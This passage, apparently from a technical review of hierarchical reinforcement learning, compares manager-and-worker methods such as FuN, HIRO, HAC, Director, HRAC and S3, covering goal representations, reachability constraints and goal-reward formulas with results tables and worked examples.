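Replacing the dilated LSTM with a standard one was far more damaging. Vezhnevets and colleagues report that FuN failed "catastrophically", most likely because the recurrent gradient overwhelmed the network. This result may overstate the importance of dilation, because FuN sends gradients back through 400 steps and the flat LSTM had already performed worse at 100. A manager with a standard LSTM might have performed better if gradients were sent back through fewer steps.

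The dilated LSTM alone does not explain FuN's results either. Vezhnevets and colleagues built a flat agent around it and backpropagated gradients through the same 400 steps, but this agent generally scored below both FuN and the ordinary LSTM. The slow memory seems to help a manager but not an agent that has to choose every action.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

The following year, Nachum and colleagues tested FuN's main ideas on four tasks with the simulated ant. In Ant Gather, the ant must collect apples and avoid bombs. In Ant Maze, it must follow a bent corridor to a target. In Ant Push, it must push a block out of its way, and in Ant Fall, it must push a block into a chasm and walk across the block.

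Nachum and colleagues began with HIRO and replaced one part at a time with its equivalent from FuN. The first variant added a small network to learn a latent space, and defined the goals and the goal reward in that space. The second imitated the transition policy gradient by replacing each stored goal with one sampled close to the change the ant achieved. The third changed the goal reward from a distance to a cosine. A fourth variant combined all three changes.

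The table gives the score of the best policy within 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs, with the standard error. Ant Gather's score is the number of apples minus the number of bombs. The other rows give the proportion of successful episodes.

| Task | HIRO | With FuN's learned goal space | With FuN's manager update | With FuN's cosine reward | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Gather | 3.02 ± 1.49 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.85 ± 1.17 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
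| Ant Maze | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.16 ± 0.33 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ant Push | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.56 ± 0.39 | 0.06 ± 0.17 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ant Fall | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.22 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The combined version scored about zero on every task, even after an extensive search over its settings. The learned goal space alone is enough to cause this. Nachum and colleagues explain that HIRO's goals refer directly to the ant's position and posture, so the worker gets a useful goal reward from the first step. In a learned space, the reward is of little use until the representation becomes meaningful.

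These results do not show that the original FuN fails. The official code was not available, so Nachum and colleagues had to recreate each component. They left out the dilated LSTM, reasoning that the ant's observations are simple and complete, which is reasonable for tasks that need no memory. But they also kept HIRO's off-policy learning, whereas FuN learns on-policy. They also did not give the worker the environment reward that had helped it on Atari.

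The tasks also suit HIRO because their observations already contain the positions that make good goals, whereas Atari screens don't provide positions directly. The table is therefore strong evidence for using positions as goals when they are available, but weak evidence about what to do otherwise.

In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) introduce Director, a later manager-and-worker system that also learns from images. They write that FuN "did not demonstrate clear benefits over an LSTM baseline". They also question how much the manager contributes, since the worker receives the environment reward and could be learning the task by itself.

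The first judgement is hard to reconcile with FuN's published curves for *Frostbite* or the memory tasks, and Hafner and colleagues support it with no new runs of FuN. It is easier to defend for the Atari games overall, since FuN was ahead on only five of the ten. Their second point is a fair objection to the design, but FuN's ablations provide partial evidence against it. The version trained by the worker's gradients also learned from the environment reward, without any goal reward, and did significantly worse.

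Researchers still use FuN as a baseline. In *HERAKLES*, Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) built their own version for Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where the agent had to learn 17 goals such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. They kept the horizon and dilation at 10 and added an input describing the current task. After 250,000 steps, FuN scored 7.8 on a scale that gives extra weight to rare achievements. HERAKLES, whose upper level is a language model that names goals in words, scored 39.1. POAD, a flat agent based on a language model, scored 23.6.

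FuN collected wood, one of the simplest goals, in 73% of attempts but made a wooden pickaxe in only 11%. POAD, a flat agent, made one in 75% and HERAKLES in 47%. POAD's lead over FuN suggests that much of the gap between HERAKLES and FuN comes from the language model and not from a better hierarchy. Pretraining gives a language model some information about how wood relates to pickaxes, while FuN has to learn this from reward. Carta and colleagues also used far more computing power for HERAKLES, which trained for 200 hours on four high-end processors, compared with 20 hours on one older processor for FuN.

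FuN also appears as a baseline outside games. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs, Informers and Decision Transformers* (2025) applies it to managing a mobile radio network, where the manager sets goals for the network's performance and the worker chooses actions such as steering traffic or shaping radio beams.

FuN had much less training in the later tests than in the original experiments. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, observe that researchers typically train hierarchical agents on only millions of samples but flat agents on billions. The ant variants trained for 10 million steps and the Crafter version for 250,000, whereas FuN needed most of 200 million to get through the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Neither later test repeated the Atari experiments, so the evidence for the size of FuN's advantage there still comes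 from the original runs.

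## What a goal is made of, and whether the worker can reach it

HIRO solved the ant tasks with goals that described positions, but it scored about zero when the goals were vectors in a learned space. The kind of goal determines how many possibilities the manager has to search through and whether the worker gets a useful reward before either level has learned much.

| Kind of goal | What the manager outputs | What the worker can learn from early on |
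|---|---|---|
| Change in the raw state | A number for each position or joint angle | The distance left to the target, from the first step |
| Learned vector | A point or direction in a space that a network defines | Very little, until the network has learned a useful space |
| Discrete code | One choice from each of several short lists | Similarity to the state the code stands for, once a decoder can produce it |
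| Words | A short text describing a result | Demonstrations, or a program that checks for the result |

### Changes in the raw state

HIRO's manager outputs a desired change *g* in the ant's position and posture, so the worker's target is the current state *s* plus *g*. When the ant moves from *s* to *s′*, a fixed rule gives the worker its next goal:

g′ = s + g − s′

Adding s′ to both sides gives s′ + g′ = s + g, so the target stays in place while the ant moves. If the ant moves from 2 to 2.4 with a goal of +5, the new goal is 2 + 5 − 2.4 = 4.6. If the goal stayed at +5, the target would move from 7 to 7.4 and keep moving away as the ant advanced.

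Nachum and colleagues chose this form to avoid designing a goal space for each task, though they still decided in advance to limit the ant's goals to the positions in its observations. In a later experiment, some of the same researchers used the whole observation as the goal, and the agent performed well short of one whose goals were plain x, y coordinates. Image observations make the manager's task harder, because it would have to output a complete target image.

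### What a representation leaves out

A representation is a function *f* that turns each state into a shorter vector. The manager chooses a goal in this smaller space, and the worker's reward increases as *f* of its state gets closer to that goal. A shorter vector is easier to choose, but it may omit information required to specify a useful goal. For example, if *f* keeps only the ant's east–west coordinate and the route to the target first leads north, no goal rewards the worker for going north, however long the two levels train.

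Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much reward such omissions can cost. They write Ψ(s, g) for what an ideal worker would do over the next *c* steps, starting in state *s* with goal *g*. If no goal makes Ψ produce a certain behaviour, the manager cannot use that behaviour. They define the cost of the representation as

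SubOpt = the largest value, over all states s, of V*(s) − V_hier(s)

Here V* is the value an ideal manager achieves when it can pick any *c*-step behaviour directly, and V_hier is the value it achieves when it has to work through goals.

Not every omission has a cost. If two actions have the same effect, the manager needs a goal for only one of them. The bound therefore depends on effects. Take the simplest case, where each goal lasts one step. Suppose that for every state and action there is some goal that makes the worker do something with nearly the same result, so that the probability of any outcome differs by at most ε. Then

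SubOpt ≤ 2γ R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute terms. For a goal horizon of *c*, the bound simplifies to

SubOpt ≤ 2γ R_max ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ))

and ε becomes a weighted average of the differences at each of the *c* steps. With γ = 0.99 and *c* = 10, the last step carries 91% of the weight. This is because the manager chooses its next goal there, so all later rewards depend on where the agent has ended up.

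The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the values of two policies differ by at most 200. The one-step bound is 19,800 × ε, which is informative only if ε is below about 1%. The ten-step bound is about 2,070 × ε, which is informative for ε up to about 10%, but ε then has to cover every possible ten-step behaviour. The result is more useful as a guide to what a representation should preserve than as a guarantee for a particular agent.

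### Training a representation to preserve effects

The training method that follows from the bound uses two networks. One is the representation *f*. The other, φ, reads the current state and the next *c* actions and predicts where in the representation's space the agent will be. For each later state s_{t+k} in a stored sequence, the two networks learn together to minimise

D(f(s_{t+k}), φ) + log [ average of exp(−D(f(s̃), φ)) ]

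where D is a distance and the average runs over states s̃ drawn at random from the replay buffer. The distance on the left is small when the prediction lands near the state that followed. The average on the right is small when the prediction lands far from unrelated states. Without the average, *f* could map every state to the same point, which would make every prediction perfect and every goal useless. To do well on both, *f* has to keep the features that the starting state and the actions predict, and it can drop the rest.

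Apart from a constant, this loss measures the divergence between the true distribution of later states and the one that *f* and φ imply. The bound holds if the discounted, weighted average of that divergence is at most ε²/8 for every state and behaviour, and if the worker's goal reward includes two correction terms. In practice, Nachum and colleagues represent each behaviour by the fixed list of actions the agent took, and they minimise an average over stored experience, so states that the agent has rarely visited may have poor representations. The theory also assumes an ideal manager and worker, so it covers what the agent could express but doesn't predict what it will learn.

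They tested the method on the maze, push and fall tasks, and on two more in which the ant moves a small block. In some versions, a top-down image of 5 × 5 pixels replaced the ant's coordinates. Each result is the median of ten runs of 10 million steps. Theirs was the only learned representation that scored close to x, y goals, except in simple tasks where a point replaced the ant. Most alternatives made no progress, including one trained by the gradients of the agent's own reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a learned goal space can work, and that HIRO failed with a FuN-style space more because of how that space was trained than because it was learned.

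In one block task, moving the block changed the learned vector much more than moving the ant did. This suits the task, whose reward depends mainly on the block's position. But the representation's training loss contains no reward, so the task could have influenced the representation only through the experience the agent collected.

*HIQL* (2023) learns its goal representation without a separate loss. It trains offline, from a fixed set of recorded experience. Its value function V(s, g) estimates how good state *s* is for reaching goal *g*, and the network first compresses *g* into a vector φ(g). The manager outputs such a vector instead of a full state. If the environment is deterministic and the value function is optimal, the vector keeps everything the worker needs to choose the best action. That action leads to the most valuable next state, and the state's value depends on the goal only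 through φ(g). This guarantee does not hold for a partly trained value function.

Another difficulty is that the same goal vector may refer to different places at different points in training, because the representation is still being learned. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this by learning a distribution over possible representation functions instead of a single one. It reports more stable goals, faster learning and worker policies that transfer between tasks.

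### Director's goal autoencoder

Director learns from camera images. Its world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop, summarises the images so far as a state of 1,024 numbers. These states would make good goals for the worker, but choosing 1,024 numbers at once is hard for a manager that learns from occasional rewards.

Hafner and colleagues therefore added a goal autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a state and then reconstruct it. The encoder converts the state's 1,024 numbers into a code of eight variables, each with eight possible values. The decoder turns this code back into an approximate state. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, plus a term that encourages the encoder to use all the values. The training states come from the replay buffer, so the codes cover situations the agent has experienced.

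Every eight steps, the manager takes the encoder's place and makes eight choices, each from eight options. This gives 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, combinations, but the manager only has to output 64 probabilities. A single list with one entry for each state would be far longer, and what the manager learned about one entry would not carry over to the others. Goals made from eight separate choices can share parts, so what it learns about one goal can apply to others.

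The decoder converts the code into a 1,024-number goal state, which the worker receives instead of the code. The worker learns to make its own state similar to this goal state. If the autoencoder changes during training so that a code means something different, the worker still receives the state it should reach.

In an ablation, Hafner and colleagues removed the autoencoder and let the manager choose all 1,024 numbers directly. This worked surprisingly well in some environments but failed in those with sparser rewards. The autoencoder's compression seems to matter most when the manager has little feedback to learn from.

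### What the goal images reveal

The world model can also decode a state into an image, so a person can look at each goal. In one ant maze, the manager first chose a view of a purple wall in the middle of the maze, then the reward object, then the brown wall behind it. In Crafter, the goal images showed more wood and stone in the inventory, and later a cave to hide in as night fell. In *Pong*, they showed a higher score.

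These images are useful for finding out what the manager is aiming at, and Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use them to audit failures or monitor an agent. They omit a good deal, however:

- An image cannot show speed. When the manager directs a simulated walker with a picture of a forward-leaning body, the underlying goal probably includes a high forward velocity, but Hafner and colleagues could only infer this.
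- An image does not indicate which parts of a goal matter. In a task about collecting balloons, some goals showed the wrong wall textures, and the worker went to the balloons regardless. An observer could learn this only by watching what the worker did.
- An image is not a forecast of the next eight steps. The manager can choose goals that are much further away, and often does.

Another limit is that the *Pong* goal, a picture of a higher score, shows an observer the result the manager has set but not how the worker will achieve it.

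### Goals in words

Text goals are the easiest kind for a person to read, and later systems use them to instruct language-model sub-agents. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) uses them with two small networks in TextCraft, a text-only game based on Minecraft. Each goal is a short inventory list, such as six birch planks. Before training, a large language model reads 50 demonstrations and writes two programs. One splits a demonstration into goals, and the other checks whether the agent's inventory meets a goal. The worker first imitates the demonstrations, so it does not have to discover its first successes by chance. It then practises reaching goals, and the second program checks whether it has succeeded.

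Lu and colleagues' results show that a sensible goal can still be unsuitable for a particular worker. When they gave the worker a fixed sequence of goals taken from successful demonstrations, it completed 24% of tasks, slightly less than the 28% completed by an agent with no intermediate goals. The fixed sequence provided no way to recover when the worker missed a goal. With a trained manager that set the same style of goal, the worker completed 58%. The manager had practised in a simulation that included the already trained worker and left the state unchanged whenever the worker failed, so it learned to propose goals that this worker could achieve.

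Wrong goals reduced success more than vague ones. Success declined clearly as the goals became vaguer, with the extreme case being the agent that had no intermediate goals. Randomly swapping a quarter of the item names reduced success even more, to 9%.

### Why a manager asks for the impossible

SCOPE's manager could learn its worker's limits because the worker had already finished training. When both levels learn together, a manager that can choose any state as a goal tends to choose states the worker can't reach.

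*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) explains how this happens in Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC). When the worker misses a goal, HAC records the state it did reach as though the manager had chosen that state as the goal. These records therefore contain only goals that the worker reached within its limit of *H* steps, and the manager's critic gets no training data on goals that the worker cannot reach in that time. The critic is a neural network, so it still outputs values for those goals, and some of the values are too high. The manager learns to choose the goals with the highest values, so it increasingly chooses these overvalued goals. Further failures do not correct the values, because HAC rewrites those records too.

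Other systems have a milder version of the problem. If the worker's reward is minus its distance from the target, a goal 50 metres to the east may produce the same ten steps as a goal 5 metres to the east. The environment reward is the same for both, so the manager doesn't learn to prefer the one within reach. The only harm is that it has many more goals to explore than it needs. The harm is greater when the worker earns a reward only on arrival, because it learns nothing from a goal too distant to reach.

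Distant goals can also be useful. Director's worker earns a reward for similarity at every step, and its critic estimates the rewards beyond the eighth step, so a goal that takes much longer than eight steps to reach can still guide it. Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often settles on the most distant goals the worker can achieve. In the ant maze, the manager set fewer intermediate goals once the worker had improved.

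### Testing goals

HAC's remedy is to test some of the manager's goals and penalise it for those the worker misses. The procedure has four steps:

1. The manager proposes a goal, and HAC decides at random whether to test it. The probability is 0.3.
2. During a test, the worker follows its current policy exactly, without the random variation that it normally adds to explore.
3. If the worker has not reached the goal after *H* attempts, HAC stores a record that gives the manager a reward of −*H* for that goal. It sets the discount factor in this record to zero, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the penalty.
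4. Whether or not there was a test, HAC also stores its usual record, with the state that the worker reached in place of the missed goal.

Suppose *H* is 5 and the manager sets a goal state 12 steps away, near the final target. The worker fails to reach it in a test, so the manager receives a reward of −5. Ordinarily the manager receives −1 for a goal, or 0 if the goal completes the task.

A goal that no worker could reach in *H* steps appears only in penalty records, so its value falls to −*H*. The value of a goal that the worker can already reach barely changes. If a better worker could reach the goal but the present one cannot, its value settles between the penalty and the value in the ordinary records. Because there are more ordinary records, the manager still sets the goal and the worker gets some practice at it.

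Levy and colleagues compared this procedure with two alternatives, using agents with three levels. In the first, which had no tests, the upper levels always learned to set goals that were out of reach, and the critic gave those goals high values. In the second, HAC penalised every miss, even when the worker was exploring. Both did significantly worse than the standard procedure. Levy and colleagues think that penalising every miss led the manager to set goals that were too close, because random variation is more likely to spoil a long movement than a short one. The manager then had to learn longer sequences of goals.

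It is therefore important to turn off exploration during a test, but this means the worker tries nothing new in about a third of its attempts. The designer also has to set by hand how close the worker must get to a goal for it to count as reached. The size of the penalty is easy to set in HAC, where the critic's values always lie between −*H* and 0. In a task with other rewards, a penalty that is too small would have no effect, and one that is too large would make the manager cautious.

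### Keeping goals nearby

The manager learns from a penalty only after the worker has failed to reach a goal. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* presents HRAC, a method that discourages distant goals before the worker attempts them.

HRAC measures distance as the *shortest transition distance*, which is the average number of steps the fastest possible policy would need to get from one state to another. Two points on either side of a wall may be a metre apart but 30 steps from each other. The distance can also depend on direction, as when an agent can drop off a ledge but has to walk round to get back up. A goal is *adjacent* if it is at most *k* steps away, where *k* is the goal horizon.

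In a deterministic environment with an ideal worker, a manager limited to adjacent goals can still choose an optimal sequence of goals. If a goal is 30 steps away and *k* is 10, the worker will cover only the first ten steps of the shortest path before the manager chooses again. If the manager had instead chosen the point at the end of those ten steps, the worker could have taken the same actions. Every distant goal can be replaced with a nearby one in this way.

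Calculating these distances exactly can be as hard as training the worker, but HRAC only needs to know whether a pair of states is adjacent. It does this in three stages:

1. It keeps a table of the states that the agent has visited and uses the agent's own paths to mark which pairs are within *k* steps of each other. The table combines paths from many stages of training, so it does not depend on the skill of one version of the worker.
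2. It trains a network to place states on a map, with adjacent pairs closer together than a fixed radius and other pairs further apart. The network can then judge states that are not in the table.
3. It adds a term to the manager's loss. The term is zero when the goal lies within the radius and grows with the distance beyond it.

The last stage gives the manager more information than a penalty would, because the gradient of this term indicates not only that a goal was bad but also which way to move it.

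HRAC learned faster and scored higher than HIRO on four of five tasks, and did about as well on the fifth, a grid maze with frequent rewards. It also beat a variant that penalized the manager for non-adjacent goals. That penalty is similar to HAC's, but the variant lacks the rest of HAC's procedure. A version with a perfect table did no better than the learned one. The results average only five runs, but the comparison with the penalty variant is useful because the rest of the agent stayed the same.

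HRAC's main drawback is the size of its table, which has an entry for each pair of cells in the goal space. All five tasks used two-dimensional goals, the agent's x and y position, and in the ant tasks HRAC divided these into 1 × 1 squares. A goal with ten dimensions, each divided into ten, would have ten billion cells to pair, so the method does not extend directly to postures or images.

The theory also becomes weaker when outcomes are random. Suppose the best policy reaches a goal in 5 steps half the time and in 100 steps otherwise. The average is 52.5, so a limit of 10 steps rules the goal out, even though the policy reaches it within the limit half the time. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this average region from a *maximal* region, which includes any goal that the agent has some chance of reaching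 in *k* steps. They prove that limiting the manager to the maximal region reduces value by no more than a bound that depends on how the environment behaves. However, the maximal region treats a 1% chance of success the same as a 99% chance.

### Penalising uncertain outcomes

*S3* tries to account for that difference by adding a penalty to HRAC for goals whose results are hard to predict. A narrow doorway and a nearby junction may both be within reach, but if the worker often gets stuck in the doorway, the manager should prefer the junction.

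To estimate this uncertainty, S3 trains a network to predict where the agent will be after *c* steps, given its state and goal. The network outputs several bell curves, each with its own centre, spread and probability, so it can represent a push that sends a block either left or right. A single average would put the block in the middle. S3 then calculates the total variance across the curves. If the two results are equally likely, lie at −4 and +4, and each have a variance of 0.1, the total is 16.1, 16 of which comes from not knowing which way the block will go.

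For each goal, the manager's reward is the environment reward, minus β times the variance for that goal, plus β times the variance for the previous goal, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Each penalty is added back at the next goal, so nearly all of them cancel over an episode. This is meant to help the manager learn without changing which policy is best. To the extent that this works, the penalty affects which goals the manager tries while learning but should not make it avoid high-variance goals permanently.

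The table gives the share of successful episodes after 5 million steps, averaged over five runs, with the standard error.

| Task | S3 | HRAC | HIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 0.374 ± 0.054 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.059 ± 0.059 |
| Ant Push | 0.186 ± 0.107 | 0.180 ± 0.180 | 0.134 ± 0.101 |
| Ant Maze | 0.827 ± 0.024 | 0.832 ± 0.039 | 0.790 ± 0.067 |

Only Ant Fall shows a clear gain. A badly placed block makes that task impossible to complete, so it makes sense that reliable goals would help. On Ant Push the differences are well within the error. HRAC's mean there equals its standard error, so one run must have succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four never did. Ant Maze has few unpredictable outcomes, and the penalty made no difference there.

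The baselines are also weak. HIRO's original scores on Ant Fall and Ant Push were both higher than S3's. HIRO was trained for longer to get those scores, so the comparison is not exact, but S3's result on Ant Fall is hard to treat as an advance on the best earlier scores.

S3 also risks making the worker timid, because a worker is most predictable when it stands still. To check for this, the researchers plotted where the worker ended up at three points in training on Ant Push. Over time, its final positions moved closer to the goal and away from the area where a push would permanently block the route. This is encouraging, but it covers only one task and a few example goals.

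The variance can also be low when the worker fails. If the worker walks into the same wall every time, the result is perfectly predictable, and S3 has to rely on HRAC's adjacency term and the environment reward to steer the manager elsewhere. Early in training, a goal can look uncertain only because the worker has not yet practised it, and the penalty then discourages the manager from setting it.

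## How the worker is rewarded

The formula for the goal reward determines which behaviour counts as following the goal, whatever form the goal takes. Designers also have to decide whether to give the worker any of the environment reward.

### Four goal rewards compared

In the table, *s* is the state when the manager sets the goal *g*, and *s′* is the state the worker has reached since then. FuN averages its reward over the last ten goals, but its row shows only the term for a single goal.

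| System | What *g* is | Goal reward |
|---|---|---|
| FuN | A direction | cos(s′ − s, g) |
| HIRO | A desired change of state | −‖s + g − s′‖ |
| HAC | A target state | 0 if s′ is close enough to g, otherwise −1 |
| Director | A target state | (g/m) · (s′/m), where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s′‖ |

Suppose a robot is at (2, 3) on a map and the manager wants it to move by (+4, 0), to (6, 3). It ends at (5, 4), a movement of (+3, +1). The cosine between the requested and actual movements is 12 / (4 × √10), or about 0.95. The robot is one unit short and one unit too far north, so the negative distance is −√2, or about −1.41. If the designer counts a goal as reached only within one unit, the robot has missed and the sparse reward is −1. Director's *max-cosine* formula compares the goal and final positions as vectors from the origin and gives 42/45, or about 0.93.

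The differences are clearer with other end points:

| Robot ends at | Cosine | Negative distance | Sparse | Max-cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4), near the target | 0.95 | −1.41 | −1 | 0.93 |
| (3, 3), well short | 1.00 | −3.00 | −1 | 0.60 |
| (12, 3), far past it | 1.00 | −6.00 | −1 | 0.53 |
| (6, 3), on the target | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The cosine reward trains the worker to head in the right direction. A robot that drifts 18 degrees off course scores lower than one that stops after a quarter of the distance, and the robot gets no extra reward for stopping at the target.

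The negative distance reward trains the worker to reach the target and stay there. Every movement towards the target raises the reward, so the worker gets partial credit from the first step. However, the size of this reward depends on the units. If every coordinate doubled, the reward at (5, 4) would fall to −2.83, while both cosine rewards would stay the same.

The sparse reward gives no partial credit, so a near miss earns the same as never moving. But each step earns −1 until the worker arrives, so the worker learns to take the quickest route, whatever its shape. Levy and colleagues chose this reward partly because short paths are easier to learn.

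Max-cosine is highest when the state matches the goal in both direction and length, and its scale is the same for every goal. The map coordinates here stand in for Director's states, which each consist of 1,024 numbers. The units of those numbers have no obvious meaning, so a fixed scale is more useful there.

### Scoring well without doing what was meant

Director uses max-cosine because the ordinary cosine compares only the directions of the state and the goal from the origin. With the ordinary cosine, the robot could stand at (0.2, 0.1) and earn a perfect 1 for the goal (6, 3), although it is more than six units away. If the manager then asked for (−6, 3), the robot could earn another 1 by moving only 0.4 units, to (−0.2, 0.1). Hafner and colleagues explain that this reward encourages the worker to stay near the origin of the latent space, where a small movement in the right direction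 satisfies any goal. Max-cosine divides both vectors by the length of the longer one before taking their dot product, so the robot at (0.2, 0.1) earns only 0.03 for the goal (6, 3).

Hafner and colleagues also tested three other rewards. The first was the plain inner product of goal and state, and the second divided that product by the goal's squared length. Both have the opposite loophole, because a worker that goes twice as far as the goal in the same direction earns twice the reward. Both still performed well across the tasks, as max-cosine did. The third, negative distance, did substantially worse. They suspect this is because a goal can set some of its numbers to zero, and an inner product ignores those parts of the state, while negative distance requires the worker to bring them to zero. The comparison did not include the ordinary cosine, so it is unclear how much the loophole in that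 reward affects performance.

Nachum and colleagues found the opposite for HIRO, which did worse with a cosine reward than with negative distance. However, HIRO's cosine measures the direction of a change, while Director's measures the direction of a state. The two methods also use different spaces. In HIRO's space of positions and joint angles, a smaller distance generally means a better match, but distances in Director's learned space may mean very little. A goal reward therefore has to suit the space it is used in, and neither result shows that one formula is better in general.

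Even when goals are positions, a reward based on distance can mislead the worker. For example, a wall might run just in front of the target at (6, 3), with a gap five units to the north. A robot against the wall at (5, 3) earns −1 at every step, and walking to the gap would first lower its reward to about −5. Over a short goal horizon, the worker may earn more by staying where it is. A sparse reward removes this incentive because the robot earns −1 per step wherever it waits.

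In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested how much such methods depend on suitable coordinates. They replaced the ant's x and y position in its observations with a 20-ray range sensor. HIRO and HAC then did no better than a flat agent, whose success rate was almost zero. Both methods still struggled to learn to walk when the target was directly in front of the ant. The test is harsh because these goal rewards need a meaningful distance, which the new observations did not supply, but a real robot may also lack map coordinates.

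### Learning from missed goals

A sparse reward is hard to learn from because an untrained worker hardly ever reaches its goal. HAC addresses this with *hindsight goal relabelling*, which treats a state that the worker happened to reach as though it had been the goal. The idea comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method for flat agents.

Suppose the robot takes five actions towards (6, 3) and ends at (5, 4). HAC stores the five ordinary records, each with a reward of −1. It also stores a copy of each with the goal and the reward left blank. After the last action, it picks one of the states the robot reached, say (5, 4), and fills it in as the goal in every copy. The first four copies get a reward of −1 and the fifth gets 0, because the fifth action reached the new goal. HAC sets the discount factor in the fifth copy to zero, so nothing later affects its value.

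Every attempt therefore yields at least one success, and the copies are accurate because these actions do lead to (5, 4). The worker's critic is a neural network, so what it learns about (5, 4) can improve its estimates for nearby goals, including (6, 3). HAC relabels the manager's experience in a similar way, but there relabelling also has to account for changes in the worker's behaviour.

In a variant tested in HIRO, Nachum and colleagues relabelled the worker's records with randomly sampled goals and recalculated the rewards, which is possible because the distance formula gives a value for any goal. Training was faster at first, but performance soon plateaued. They suggest that the worker had to learn to satisfy almost any goal, rather than only those the manager would set.

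HAC's worker stands to gain more from relabelling than HIRO's, because it would otherwise see almost no successes, while HIRO's already gets a graded reward on every step. HAC also picks goals that the worker has just reached, so the worker practises on goals within its ability. In direct comparisons on three simulated robotics tasks, a two-level HAC significantly outperformed HIRO, but the systems also train their managers differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of relabelling for the worker.

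### The case for reward hiding and the case for mixing

A worker rewarded only for following the manager's goals, as in the 1992 system, can practise before the agent first succeeds at the task and can reuse its skills on new tasks. It is also more predictable. A worker that is rewarded for the task as well may ignore a goal, and the manager then can't learn what that goal leads to.

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) illustrates the last point with a small game. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match, so each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose one player becomes the manager and sets A as the goal for the other, the worker, who is now rewarded 1 for choosing A and 0 for choosing B. The worker will choose A whatever the manager does, so the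 manager can choose B and earn the task's reward.

Mixing environment reward into the worker's reward can help because goals leave out details that matter. In Ant Gather, a goal might specify a position but not the bomb on the way there. A worker rewarded only for reaching the position may walk over the bomb, and the manager can prevent this only by setting goals that steer around it. A worker that also receives the environment reward can learn to avoid bombs by itself. In earlier work, Vezhnevets and colleagues (on Atari) and Manenti and Iannelli (in a grid world) found that workers did better with some environment reward than with goals alone.

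The worker may learn the task but ignore the manager's goals, as happened when Jameson gave both levels of his pole balancer the same reward.

### Director with and without task reward

Hafner and colleagues compared two versions of Director's worker on 55 Atari games, 20 visual control tasks, Crafter and DeepMind Lab. The standard worker receives only the goal reward. The second maximises the goal return with a weight of 1 plus the task return with a weight of 0.5.

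The standard version learned many of these tasks, and the researchers conclude that task reward for the worker was less important than they had expected. The mixed version still scored higher. It closed the remaining gap to DreamerV2, a flat agent that uses the same kind of world model, and passed DreamerV2's median score on Atari.

The standard version provides better evidence that the hierarchy works, because its worker can succeed at a task only by following useful goals. The mixed version matches DreamerV2, but this result is harder to interpret because the worker could be learning the task by itself, which is also Hafner and colleagues' objection to FuN. Most of these tasks also need little long-term planning, so they favour a worker that can respond to the task directly.

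Other additions to the worker's reward have helped less. Director gives its manager a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and when the worker also received it, the ant moved its legs too chaotically to learn the maze. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) presents G4RL, which adds a reward at each level of HIRO or HRAC. Adding it at both levels worked best, but adding it only for the manager helped more than adding it only for the worker, especially when task rewards were rare. The researchers conclude that the worker's added reward mainly refines local behaviour and does little for exploration.

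### A manager with many workers

Ahilan and Dayan tested reward hiding in a hierarchy whose levels are separate agents. In their main task, each "listener" must go to a particular coloured landmark, but only a "speaker", which cannot move, can see which one. The usual approach gives the whole team one reward based on how far the listeners are from their correct landmarks.

In their method, Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies (FMH), the speaker is the manager, and only the speaker receives that reward. Each of its messages names a landmark, and a listener is rewarded for approaching that landmark, even if it is the wrong one. Ahilan and Dayan compared FMH with two methods that use the shared reward: DDPG, which trains each agent separately, and MADDPG, which pools the agents' observations and actions during training. The table shows the mean reward per episode after 100,000 training episodes. Values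 closer to zero are better.

| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 |

In FMH, a listener's reward depends only on its own goal and position. With a shared reward, the team's score can fall because of the others even when a listener goes to the right place. MADDPG did slightly better than FMH with one listener and few landmarks, but its performance collapsed as the task grew, while FMH's declined only a little.

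Ahilan and Dayan checked whether two other advantages explained FMH's results. Its workers trained for 10,000 episodes before the manager began to learn, but even without this head start, FMH did substantially better than the alternatives. Its manager also had to repeat each message for eight steps, but the same rule did not significantly improve MADDPG.

A third advantage is that the designers specified in advance which landmark each message stood for, whereas the shared-reward teams had to invent a code. Ahilan and Dayan did not test a team that received both the shared reward and the goal reward, so it is unclear whether hiding the task reward matters or whether the fixed meanings are enough.

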